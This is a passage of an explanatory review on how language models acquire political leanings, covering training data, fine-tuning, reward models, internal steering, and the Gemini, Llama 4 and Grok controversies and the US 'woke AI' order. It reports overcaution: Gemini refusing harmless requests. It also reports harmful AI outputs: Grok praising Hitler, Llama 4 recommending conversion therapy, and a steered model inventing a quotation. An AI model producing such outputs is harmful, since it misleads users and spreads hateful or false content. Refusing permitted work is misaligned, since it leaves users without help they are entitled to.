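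The tests' verdicts, with the reference point behind each, are as follows:

| Test | Reference point | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Political quizzes (Sakhawat and colleagues) | The centre of the quiz | About 96% of models on the libertarian left |
| Washington Post | Both sides present in 30 words | GPT-5.5 one-sidedly left in 80% of answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7% |
| Replication, no system prompt or fringe questions | Both sides present at any length | GPT-5.5 one-sidedly left in 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 0% |
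| Replication, stricter scoring | No preference for either side's arguments | Some left preference in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's |
| Convovo | An even split between the parties' candidates | GPT-6.1 Sol 97% Democratic, Grok 4.7 92% Republican |
| OpenAI's five kinds of bias | The company's own standard of objectivity | Signs of bias in under 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses |
| Anthropic's paired prompts | Equal treatment of opposing requests | Even-handedness from 66% (Llama 4) to 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

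## How do training and tuning choices change a model's political answers?

In the Convovo test, GPT-6.1 Sol kept picking Democrats when internet search was turned off, which suggests that the preference came from its training. But training has several stages, and a developer's choices at any of them could shift the model's political answers. To find out which stage matters, researchers either change one part of the training and measure how much the answers change, or compare copies of a model from before and after a stage. The first method gives better evidence of cause, though most of these experiments used models that are older or much smaller than those in today's chatbots.

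### The text a model learns from

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, continued the pretraining of two early language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on partisan text. They assembled six collections of similar size, three from news sites (left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning) and three matching ones from the forum site Reddit. They filtered out probable hate speech so that any change would come from ordinary partisan writing. Then they gave the models the Political Compass test, which has two axes running from −10 to 10, and used its centre as the reference point.

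The models generally moved towards the politics of the text they were trained on. In the largest shift, training on left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal). Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news text by 0.64. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push the model to the ends of the scale.

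The new leanings also affected tasks that involved no political questions. When Feng and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech, those already trained on left-leaning text were slightly better at recognising attacks on Black people, while those already trained on right-leaning text were slightly better at recognising attacks on white people. In a test of misinformation detection, versions trained on one side's text were stricter with the other side's media.

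In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) studied the public training data of Pythia, Falcon 2 and OLMo 3, which are newer than RoBERTa and GPT-2. They sampled about 145,000 to 474,000 documents from each dataset and had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
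|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Pretraining, Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining, Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining, OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining, OLMo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Example answers | Fine-tuning, OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | Preference training, OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

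More than nine in ten documents were neutral, but left-leaning text outnumbered right-leaning text in every dataset, most of all in the fine-tuning data. The true imbalance may be larger, because the two models used to classify the documents missed left-leaning pieces more often than right-leaning ones when tested on news articles that people had already labelled.

Ceron and colleagues also recorded whether the documents supported or opposed eight policy positions, such as a larger welfare state or stricter migration rules. They then asked the models to respond to 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, putting each statement in 72 forms and sampling 30 answers to each form. The models tended to take the side that was more common in their training text, most firmly where the text was most one-sided. Their correlation with the text averaged 0.88. OLMo 3 already leaned in the same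 direction before fine-tuning, which raised its correlation only from 0.91 to 0.96.

These correlations fit the idea that models learn political leanings from their training text, but each one rests on only eight policy areas, and nobody changed the text to see whether the model's answers would change too. OLMo 3's fine-tuning examples also leaned the same way as its pretraining text, so its results don't show what happens when a developer tunes a model to lean the other way from its pretraining text.

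### Fine-tuning on purpose and by accident

Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, tried tuning in several directions. He started with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model that he and others had found to lean left, and made three versions of it:

- **LeftWingGPT** learned from publications such as *The Atlantic*, books by left-leaning writers and left-leaning answers that GPT-3.5 had written to order. The material came to 34,434 passages and 7.6 million tokens.
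- **RightWingGPT** learned from publications such as *National Review*, books by right-leaning writers and right-leaning answers written in the same way. It had 31,848 passages and 6.8 million tokens.
- **DepolarizingGPT** learned from the work of a think tank that tries to combine left-wing and right-wing ideas, along with answers written on the same principles. It had 14,293 passages and 17.1 million tokens.

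Rozado used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service and made two passes through the data, which he says took only modest computing power. On 11 political tests, LeftWingGPT moved left, RightWingGPT moved right and DepolarizingGPT ended up closer to the centre. So an outsider with a few thousand articles and no access to the model's inner workings could override much of what its developer had done.

Rozado set out to change the model's politics, but Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) showed in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* that a developer can do so unintentionally. They fine-tuned the newer GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with dry, academic answers that favoured either free markets or government intervention. The answers mentioned no parties or politicians, and OpenAI's automatic screening accepted them. The researchers then asked the tuned models about other subjects, such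 as criminal justice and the environment. Another model scored each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left), and they compared the scores with those of the original GPT-4.1.

| Fine-tuning examples | Number | Average shift on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | 0.168 to the left |
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | 0.186 to the right |
| Left-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | 0.131 to the left |
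| Right-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | 0.135 to the right |
| Workplace advice with a focus on diversity | 50 | 0.152 to the left |

The last three datasets resemble what a company might use to build an ordinary business assistant. For example, the workplace advice covered hiring and performance reviews, but it explained individual complaints in terms of wider structures and took the affected employee's point of view. Fifty such examples moved the model almost as far left as 200 answers on economics. Even a balanced set of economics answers moved GPT-4.1 somewhat to the right, perhaps because the original model was further left than those answers.

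Tuning barely changed the answers to a control question about whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, so it hadn't simply disturbed every answer. But it did shift the answers to a seemingly unrelated question about whether to turn left or right at a fork. The original model chose right 45% of the time, compared with 36% for the version with left-leaning economics and 49% for the version with right-leaning economics.

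Graham and colleagues think the model infers what kind of person would write the training answers, then answers other questions as that person would. Their comparison of fine-tuning with prompting only partly supports this idea. Putting five of the economics answers in the prompt, with no training, reproduced most of the shift on economics but much less of the shift on other subjects. Fine-tuning therefore did more than bring out an association that a few examples could trigger.

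Some of the tuned models also gave extreme answers. The right-leaning economics model scored 0.28 for extremity on prompts that probed for hard-right views, compared with 0.09 for the original model. It also scored 0.31 on prompts that probed for hard-left views, compared with 0.11 for the original. Ideology alone can't explain both increases, so the tuning may also have weakened the model's general caution.

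Diluting the data with an equal amount of general-purpose examples reduced the political shift, but not reliably. The model with left-leaning economics kept about half of its shift and still leaned further left in all ten subject areas, while the model with right-leaning economics kept a significant shift in only two. In a smaller model, Google's Gemma 3, the undiluted data moved answers by only 0.09 to the left and 0.04 to the right. Political documents make up less than 3% of OLMo 3's fine-tuning data, so the same examples would probably have less effect in a large developer's mixture than in a customer's small dataset.

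### Whose opinions human feedback brings in

RLHF can pass the raters' politics on to a model. It can also make the model give the answer preferred by a small majority of raters almost every time, as in the 55–45 example.

The best-known early evidence comes from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave nine models nearly 1,500 multiple-choice questions from Pew's opinion polls and compared the answers with those of the American public and of 60 groups within it. According to Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023), models trained only on internet text tended to give answers closer to those of people with conservative views, lower incomes and less education. Models tuned with human feedback gave answers closer to those of liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. Some newer models gave answers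 approving of President Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, while the public was divided.

Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group did not remove the mismatch between its answers and that group's views. People over 65, Mormons and widowed people were among those whose views the models reflected worst. A model can therefore differ widely from the average citizen in ways that a left–right score doesn't capture.

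The comparison did not isolate the raters' influence, because the tuned models differed from the internet-only models in other ways and the companies had written the guidelines that raters followed. The finding about internet-only models seems to conflict with later work. Ceron and colleagues found that the OLMo 3 base model, the version before fine-tuning, leaned left, while Rozado found that five base models scored close to the centre.

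The different reference points explain some of this. A model can be more conservative than the American public on Pew's questions and still agree with more left-wing than right-wing statements from European voting guides. The models also differed, and base models are hard to question. In Rozado's tests, 42% of base models' responses were invalid, compared with 11% for conversational models, and the base models' scores were almost indistinguishable from those of random answers. Rozado therefore calls his result for base models inconclusive.

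### Reward models that learn only facts

If raters' opinions caused the left lean, training without those opinions should remove it. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested something close to this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They first found that three publicly available reward models, all trained on ordinary human preferences, each gave higher scores to left-leaning statements. Then they trained their own reward models only to score true statements above false ones.

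The researchers trained three sizes of Pythia on each of four sets of facts and falsehoods: scientific questions, claims based on Wikipedia, questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, and simple facts about the world that language models had generated. To measure political lean, they compared each model's scores for 13,855 pairs of statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and training set. Larger models usually leaned further left.

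Before training, Fulay and colleagues removed the political content they found in the sets of facts, so that content can't have caused the lean. They searched for political keywords, checked the matches by hand and had a language model look through samples for anything the keywords missed. Political content made up about 2% of one set and less than 1% of the others, and most of it was facts about climate change and politicians.

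Style was another possible explanation. If false statements contained "not" more often than true ones, and right-leaning statements did too, a reward model could learn to mark down right-leaning statements for their wording. The researchers tested this by training a very simple model whose only input was short runs of words. It showed a similar political pattern on the generated facts, so style may explain the result there, but it did not show that pattern on the other three sets.

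The lean also varied by topic. The fact-trained models favoured left-leaning statements on climate, energy and labour unions, but right-leaning ones on taxes and the death penalty. Fulay and colleagues note that earlier work by Ethan Perez and others also found that language models gave right-leaning answers on some topics.

The experiment shows that a model can come to lean left without human preference ratings. It doesn't show that truth leans left, and Fulay and colleagues leave the cause open. The Pythia models had already learned from The Pile, where Ceron and colleagues counted about five left-leaning documents for every two right-leaning ones. Training on facts may have brought out associations from that text, such as a link between a scientific tone and left-leaning conclusions. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the political statements, and its left-leaning ones may have been more convincing.

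### Before and after tuning

Comparing a base model with its tuned version measures the combined effect of everything a developer does after pretraining. *Amazing, They All Lean Left* (Neuman, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B before and after tuning on 12 scales of political attitudes. On average, the tuned version scored 11% further to the liberal side.

That average depends heavily on one scale. On a measure of sexism, the two versions differed by 95% of the possible range, because the base model strongly agreed with every statement. Without that scale, the average difference falls to about 3%. Tuning made the model's answers more liberal on seven scales and more conservative on four, and left one unchanged. The base model also strongly agreed with a statement calling for a "mighty leader", so it may have tended to agree with any statement. If so, tuning made it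 better at answering questionnaires, and only part of the measured change was political.

Neuman and colleagues also asked seven chatbots to estimate how much of their lean came from fine-tuning, and averaged the answers. The average was close to the measured 11%, but it is hardly independent confirmation because, as the researchers acknowledge, the models have no record of how each training stage affected them.

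*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight models through role-played dilemmas, such as whether to support a new labour union, and scored the values in their answers from −100 (conservative) to 100 (liberal). A Qwen model labelled as a base version scored 25.7, and its tuned counterpart scored 26.1. The version names in the results indicate that both models had probably already been tuned, so the similar scores are weak evidence that tuning makes no difference. The study is more useful for identifying which values lie behind a model's political lean than for finding the stage of training at which the lean begins.

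The clearest evidence comparing models before and after tuning concerns countries, not political parties. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared the base and tuned versions of seven models from American, French and Chinese companies. They described disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked which side had acted more justifiably. They swapped the countries' roles and the order of their names, and also asked which side had acted *less* justifiably. A model with a real preference should then name the other country.

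Before tuning, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 had almost no preference for or against China. Afterwards, it favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. All three Western models moved against China after tuning, and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it, the exception being 01.AI's Yi. Only Qwen clearly favoured China after tuning. With seven models, the match between the direction a model moved and its maker's region could still be chance. If each model had been equally likely to move either way, a match at least this lopsided would occur about one time in eight.

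A base model may also have a preference that a forced choice doesn't reveal. Bladon and Bent got clear results from most of the base models, including Qwen's, but the base version of the French model Mistral almost never answered with either permitted letter.

For Qwen, at least, the change during tuning was large and hard to undo with instructions. In a follow-up test, a system prompt to answer neutrally reduced the odds in China's favour from about 22:1 to about 4:1. In the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, an instruction to be neutral also reduced the slant that American readers perceived.

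### A partisan direction inside a model

Researchers can also look inside a finished model for where it represents partisanship. A model turns each token of text into a list of numbers, then revises the list in a series of steps called layers. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token at each. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through the tuned version of this model and recorded the numbers at every layer. It then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on each layer's numbers to predict whether a Republican or a Democrat had written the tweet.

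The probe defines a direction in a space with 4,096 dimensions. The further a tweet's numbers lie along that direction, the more Republican the tweet looks. In the earliest layers the probe did little better than guessing, but by layer 18 it separated the parties well. Given one random tweet from each party, it placed the Republican one further along the direction about 94% of the time. The model's layers contained more information about party than its answers showed. When Tam asked it to name the author's party, it was right 64.4% of the time, although many of the tweets had no political content.

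Tam then changed the numbers at layer 18 while the model was writing. A small example with two numbers instead of 4,096 shows the method. Suppose the model's state is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the partisan direction is (1, 0):

- Removing the partisan component gives (0, 4).
- Pushing the state to the right by 20% of its length gives (4, 4).
- Pushing it to the left by the same amount gives (2, 4).

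The remaining layers then work from the altered state. Tam tried this on 150 unfinished sentences and questions, with pushes of 15% to 30%. When she pushed the model left, it completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for universal coverage. When she pushed it right, it wrote that the policy would be a nightmare for taxpayers, and attributed this to a Republican congressman in a quotation it appears to have invented. The pushes also changed some answers to questions that weren't obviously political. Asked for good places to move to, the model recommended cities such as Portland and Seattle after a left push, and Oklahoma City and Omaha after a right push, though its advice on cars hardly changed.

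Tam altered the direction and the model's answers changed, which is stronger evidence that the direction affects the answers than the probe's accuracy alone. But the change didn't always produce the expected position. Whichever way Tam pushed the model, its answers were against repealing Obamacare, and only the sources it cited differed. The direction separates the two parties' tweets, so it may capture vocabulary and favoured authorities as much as policy views.

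Removing the partisan component did not reliably make the model neutral either. The altered model gave a plain biography of Bernie Sanders, but it still called Medicare for All a step back for patient care and still leaned left on Obamacare. Tam suggests that partisanship may occupy several directions, or that later layers may restore it. The experiment used only one small model, but it suggests that removing a single direction may not be enough to eliminate political bias.

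### Must a harmless and honest model lean left?

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that a model trained to be harmless and honest cannot be politically neutral. In his view, training for harmlessness rewards avoiding harm, discrimination and exclusion, which are central concerns of the left, while companies' guidelines leave out values that matter more to conservatives, such as loyalty, authority and sanctity. He says training for honesty makes a model follow expert consensus, which people on the far right are more likely to reject on subjects such as climate change and vaccines. He concludes that critics who want to remove the left lean are in effect arguing against safe and truthful AI.

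Two findings lend some support to the mechanism. In *PoliticsBench*, most models scored much higher on egalitarianism and shared responsibility than on tradition and deference to authority. Fulay and colleagues' reward models leaned left after training only on facts.

The claim that training a model to be harmless and honest must push it left is hard to defend. People on both sides want to prevent harm but disagree about who suffers it. An opponent of abortion counts harm to the fetus, and a supporter of strict sentencing counts harm to future victims. A rule against causing harm therefore favours the left only after someone has decided which harms to count. Honesty doesn't necessarily favour the left either, because facts alone can't settle questions of value. The reward models trained on facts leaned right on taxes and the death penalty.

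Gemini is a more direct problem for the argument. Hagendorff includes Google DeepMind among the companies that train their models to be harmless and honest. Yet American readers found almost no average slant in Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Neuman and colleagues found no measurable lean in Gemini 2.5 Flash, using the model's own estimate of the typical American as the reference point. In *PoliticsBench*, a later Gemini model did express mostly liberal values when role-play forced it to take sides. Hagendorff could reply that the values are still there and that Gemini merely keeps them out of its default responses. Even so, a company that wants its answers to seem fair to both parties apparently doesn't have to give up harmlessness to get close. (RightWingGPT is a weaker counterexample, because Rozado did not train it to be harmless or honest.)

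Hagendorff also treats a well-justified lean as unbiased. That holds if we measure bias against a particular ethical theory, but not if we measure it against the average citizen. Showing that a lean is hard to avoid would not settle which standard to use.

### Raters, sources, staff and a moving centre

Other explanations don't imply that the lean is inevitable. Neuman and colleagues propose four overlapping causes: the text that models learn from, the people who rate the models' answers, the dominance of liberal ideas in academic ethics, and companies' wish to avoid controversial answers. They reject the idea that programmers put their own politics into the models. Their case for this rests partly on the models' explanations of their own behaviour. Those explanations are weak evidence, because a model can repeat a common account of its training without any access to the facts.

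The similarity between companies' models is better evidence. Rozado found left-leaning answers in most of the 24 conversational models he tested, including models from France, China and Elon Musk's xAI. The staff of all these companies are unlikely to have shared the same politics and a wish to spread them. A shared source of text is a simpler explanation, and Ceron and colleagues found almost the same political positions in the pretraining datasets, even though the datasets barely overlapped. Rozado suggests that developers may also have fine-tuned their models on answers written by ChatGPT and so passed on its lean, but he doubts that this could account for every model.

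Staff can still influence a model's answers through the instructions they write and the data they choose. Bladon and Bent's results are hard to explain by shared training text alone, because the base models were mostly alike and became more different after tuning. Together, the two sets of findings suggest that models start out similar because of shared text, and that each company's tuning then moves its model away from that starting point, sometimes a long way.

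A model's political lean can also grow or shrink while the model itself stays the same, because public opinion moves, as it has on the death penalty since the 1990s. Fulay and colleagues point out that almost any factual question may become political, as climate change did, and a model that kept giving the same accurate answer would then begin to look partisan. New text can also bring political change into a model. Feng and colleagues split their partisan text at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, and the later text usually moved models further from the centre than the earlier text did.

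### Telling a choice from a side effect

Rozado's three models show that a developer can choose a model's politics, and xAI has openly tried to make Grok an alternative to "woke" chatbots. The diversity advice in Graham and colleagues' study and the lists of facts in Fulay's show that a political lean can also appear when a developer is trying to do something else. A company that selects raters for careful writing, or examples for politeness, may change its model's politics without meaning to, though people who complain about a model's politics often assume that someone chose them.

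Researchers can rarely tell from the answers alone which of these happened. Bladon and Bent could not tell whether Alibaba wanted Qwen to favour China or whether the preference came from tuning for some other purpose. They also could not tell which tuning step caused it, because companies publish too little about the process. Researchers could narrow the possibilities if they had copies of the model from each step, the training data and the raters' guidelines. OLMo 3's developers have published much of this, but the companies behind the most widely used chatbots have not.

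A company that chose its model's political lean can change its instructions. But if the lean is a side effect, the instructions may already call for neutrality, as OpenAI's guidelines for reviewers did in 2023, and rewriting them may achieve little. The company would have to look for the cause in its data and test the model on topics the data never mentioned. For example, a company that tuned a model on workplace advice would need to test it on crime and the environment, because its answers about hiring could look exactly as intended.

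## What happens when a company or government pushes a model in one political direction?

Between 2024 and 2026, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and the US government each tried to correct a bias in AI systems, and each attempt brought new complaints. Several of the complaints were about mistakes that neither the left nor the right wanted, such as false history. A developer can correct those mistakes without taking a side, so the four cases do not prove that pleasing one side must anger the other.

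### Google's Gemini images

Google added an image generator to its Gemini app in early February 2024 and tuned it to show a range of people. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explained that the company did this because Gemini has users all over the world, and someone who asks for a picture of football players may not want them all to be of one ethnicity.

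Users soon found that the tool also varied people's race in images where doing so was historically inaccurate. Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) mentions pictures of Black founding fathers and racially diverse Nazi soldiers. Musk and other critics called Google "woke", and the company had paused the feature by 22 February, according to Morris's *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (2024).

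Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, blamed two errors. First, Google had tuned the model to show a range of people, but hadn't accounted for requests where that was clearly wrong. Second, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests it wrongly treated as sensitive. He wrote that a user who asks for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that.

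A picture has to give each person some appearance, so it can't present both sides the way a balanced response does. People may reasonably disagree about what the tool should show when a request leaves appearance open, but the founding fathers' appearance is a matter of record. Google could therefore have kept the varied football players and corrected the historical pictures. That would have addressed the critics' main complaint without giving up Google's original aim.

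Seventeen months after Google withdrew the pictures, the White House cited them in its order against "woke AI" and said they came from a model trained to put diversity ahead of accuracy. Google also blames the model's tuning, but says the company never wanted inaccurate pictures.

### Meta's Llama 4

Meta announced Llama 4 on 5 April 2025 and presented it as a correction to the left lean that, it said, all leading language models had historically shown on debated political and social topics. Meta said it wanted Llama to "understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue", and that the new model refused below 2% of questions on such topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. Outsiders could not tell which part of the training Meta had changed. Vaibhav Srivastav of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, told Axios that little is publicly known about how companies tune their models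 after pretraining.

Critics thought Meta was trying to please the new administration. Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute called the change "a pretty blatant ideological play", and 404 Media expressed the same view in its headline, *Facebook Pushes Its Llama 4 AI Model to the Right*. Jesse Dodge of the Allen Institute for AI objected to the boast about refusals because he considers refusals an important part of a usable model.

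Jenni Olson of the LGBTQ organisation GLAAD recalls in Tech Policy Press' *GLAAD Maps Where AI Fails LGBTQ People and How to Fix It* that Meta's promise to present both sides seemed like a red flag, so GLAAD investigated. It found that Llama 4 recommended conversion therapy, the discredited practice of trying to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. According to Gay Express' *Meta Under Fire After AI Recommends ‘Conversion Therapy’*, the response included the caveat that many professionals criticise the practice for its potential harm. GLAAD posted on 21 April that legitimising the practice was "unacceptable". It told Axios that all major medical, psychiatric and psychological organisations had condemned conversion therapy, and that "both-sidesism" gave junk science the same standing as established research.

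Meta promised to present both sides of contentious issues, while GLAAD judged Llama's answer on conversion therapy by expert consensus. These standards conflict only if conversion therapy counts as a contentious issue. Meta could have treated its effects as a medical question and still presented both sides on taxes or immigration. So GLAAD's complaint was not simply the reverse of the conservative one, and Meta could have addressed it without moving Llama's other answers back to the left.

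The answer also does not prove that the correction caused the problem. Testing that would require asking Llama 3.3 the same questions and comparing the replies. Earlier models had similar faults. GLAAD's *Build for Everyone* (2026) cites a 2024 UNESCO study in which Llama 2 generated negative content about gay people in about 70% of instances, well before Meta announced any push for balance. The Llama 4 answer nevertheless remained a standard example. Axios' *GLAAD warns AI could deepen anti-LGBTQ bias* (2026) lists it among the harms in GLAAD's June 2026 report, published over a year after the model's release.

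Meta does not seem to have won over conservatives either. Stray and colleagues found that, a year after Meta announced the correction, people on the liberal side of an issue still approved of Llama's default responses more than people on the conservative side did. The gap may have been wider for Llama 3.3, which they did not test.

### Grok's changing instructions

Musk promoted Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots, and in 2025 xAI repeatedly changed the instructions that governed Grok's replies on X, his social network. In May, Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company then began publishing Grok's system prompts.

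In early July, xAI added an instruction for Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Within days, Grok was posting antisemitic remarks and praising Hitler. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, called the posts dangerous. xAI removed the new instruction and apologised. It mainly blamed a separate update that had restored old instructions, including one to match the tone of the post Grok was answering, which xAI said had led Grok to copy extremist users.

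Grok's posts praising Hitler failed almost any standard of neutrality. Conservatives who wanted Grok to be more critical of progressive ideas had no reason to want such posts, so the complaints didn't come only from Musk's political opponents. Graham and colleagues found a similar effect on a smaller scale in GPT-4.1, where tuning on right-leaning economics also made the model's answers on unrelated topics more extreme.

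Musk also intervened over individual answers. Brookings recounts that in July, a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called this "idiotic" and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day, a new version answered "sub-replacement fertility rates", meaning too few births to keep the population stable. Brookings researchers think fine-tuning most likely caused Grok's political changes, but new instructions are a simpler explanation for an overnight change because they need no retraining.

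The New York Times put the same political questions to the May and July versions of Grok. By July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, particularly those on government and the economy. Because the questions stayed the same, the shift is good evidence that the model changed, wherever it started politically.

The evidence about where Grok ended up politically is weaker, because tests disagree. Brookings found a clear shift to the right on the Political Compass compared with Rozado's 2024 results, but Grok came out as an "establishment liberal" on a Pew Research Center quiz. American readers rated it the most left-leaning major model in late summer 2025, yet in October 2026 it recommended mostly Republicans when forced to name a candidate. xAI could replace an answer overnight, but it had much less control over how Grok would seem to readers across many topics.

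### The order against "woke AI"

President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), applies to the language models that federal agencies buy. It gives three examples of the problem: the historical pictures, a model that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but did so for other races, and a model that said nobody should "misgender" a person even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Agencies may buy only models developed according to two principles.

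- **Truth-seeking:** the model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality:** the model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Its developer must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

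This definition of neutrality depends largely on what the developer intended and disclosed, rather than on the centre of a test, the average citizen or equal treatment of both sides. A developer that secretly instructed its model to favour one party would break the rule. If the same lean appeared as a side effect of training, as it did when researchers tuned GPT-4.1 on workplace advice, it would not be intentional. The order also requires the budget office to let vendors comply by disclosing ideological judgements in a system prompt, specification or evaluation. A vendor might therefore be able to sell a model with an open political stance, although the requirement for a "nonpartisan" tool seems to conflict with this.

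The order names only one example of a dogma, DEI, which comes from one side of politics. Its description of DEI includes suppressing facts about race or sex and discriminating on those grounds, but also the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. This could bring the order's two principles into conflict. Suppose an official asks why a lender approves fewer loans for one racial group than for another with similar incomes. A truthful answer might have to assess the evidence for systemic racism as one possible explanation. A cautious vendor might train its model to leave that explanation out, which would make the answer less complete.

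### From the order to the contracts

The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget, whose director issued them in December 2025. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. An agency buying a language model must ask the vendor for at least four things:

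- a policy on acceptable uses;
- a summary of the model, system or data, which often covers training, known risks and test scores;
- guides for users;
- a way to report answers that break the two principles.

An agency that wants more assurance can ask for system prompts, details of content filters, and the methods and results of bias tests, such as those that use pairs of politically opposed prompts. It can also ask what the developer changed to comply with another government's regulations, which could reveal the effect of China's rules on political content. The memo advises against demanding a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It sets no score that a model must reach, so each agency must decide how much bias is too much. The rules expire after two years unless the director extends them. They don't bind national security systems, though Vought encouraged agencies to apply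 them there.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts that many agencies use, spent much of 2026 drafting a standard clause. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* compares the first two drafts, and Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes the final text. The requirement changed considerably on its way from the order to the contracts:

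| Document | What it rules out or requires | What vendors must do |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | No manipulation in favour of "dogmas such as DEI" | Comply, or risk losing the contract |
| Budget office memo, December 2025 | The same, without naming DEI | Supply documents that show compliance |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | No manipulation in favour of dogma, with DEI as the example | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure compliance |
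| GSA draft, June 2026 | No manipulation in favour of dogma in general | "Ensure" compliance |
| GSA final clause, autumn 2026 | Accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, with uncertainty acknowledged | Use "reasonable efforts" |

The final clause became mandatory for new GSA contracts on 19 October 2026. It no longer bans partisan or ideological judgements outright. The government may still test a model for bias and for "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend its use at any time. A contractor must report any change that materially increases bias in the model's answers within seven days. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley, the contractor must also report material violations of the clause within 72 hours. The executive order requires vendors to pay the cost of removing a model if an agency ends the contract because they broke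 its terms, but GSA's clause caps that cost at 25% of the affected order's value.

The Pentagon kept more of the original language. In a memo of 20 October, it told purchasing officials that compliance with the White House directives was mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The memo included three templates, for choosing which documents to request, instructing bidders and writing the contract. Military departments can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase. A company that sells the same model through GSA and to the Army may therefore have to meet two differently worded standards.

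### The case for the order

Supporters can argue that a government has to decide what it buys, and that it shouldn't buy tools that misstate history. The order says that the federal government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market, and it leaves companies free to sell any model they like to other buyers. Someone who needs an answer from a federal agency has a stronger claim to a nonpartisan one than a commercial chatbot's customer does, because the customer can switch to another chatbot but the person can't choose a different agency.

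They can also point to evidence that the problem is real. Readers from both parties saw a left slant in most companies' models, and several tests with fixed scoring rules also showed one. If officials use these models to summarise public comments or draft guidance, even a small slant could affect a great deal of government work without anyone having voted for it.

The order is also milder than its title suggests. It directs the budget office to allow for technical limitations and different approaches, lets vendors comply through disclosure, and permits ideological answers when a user asks for them. A Democrat who worried that a future president might buy a chatbot loyal to Republicans could want most of the same safeguards.

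This argument best supports the truth-seeking principle and the disclosure rules. It gives less support to naming DEI as the only dogma, because a neutral rule would apply equally to dogmas of the right. The budget office brought the text closer to what the order's supporters say they want when it dropped that example.

### What critics object to

Democrats worry about who decides what counts as neutral. Soon after the order, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote to AI companies, arguing that using government power to change their chatbots' speech was unconstitutional, even if the claims of bias were true. Brookings describes a broader concern among Democrats that technology companies were aligning themselves with the administration.

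Civil liberties groups object mainly to vague language. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, supports testing models for bias but says she doesn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, that officials could label some content ideological and refuse to work with the company behind it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks that even a duty to be accurate and objective leaves an administration some room to press its own agenda, but he considered the final clause much less harmful than the drafts. Procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman responded to the near-disappearance of "unbiased AI principles" with "Hallelujah".

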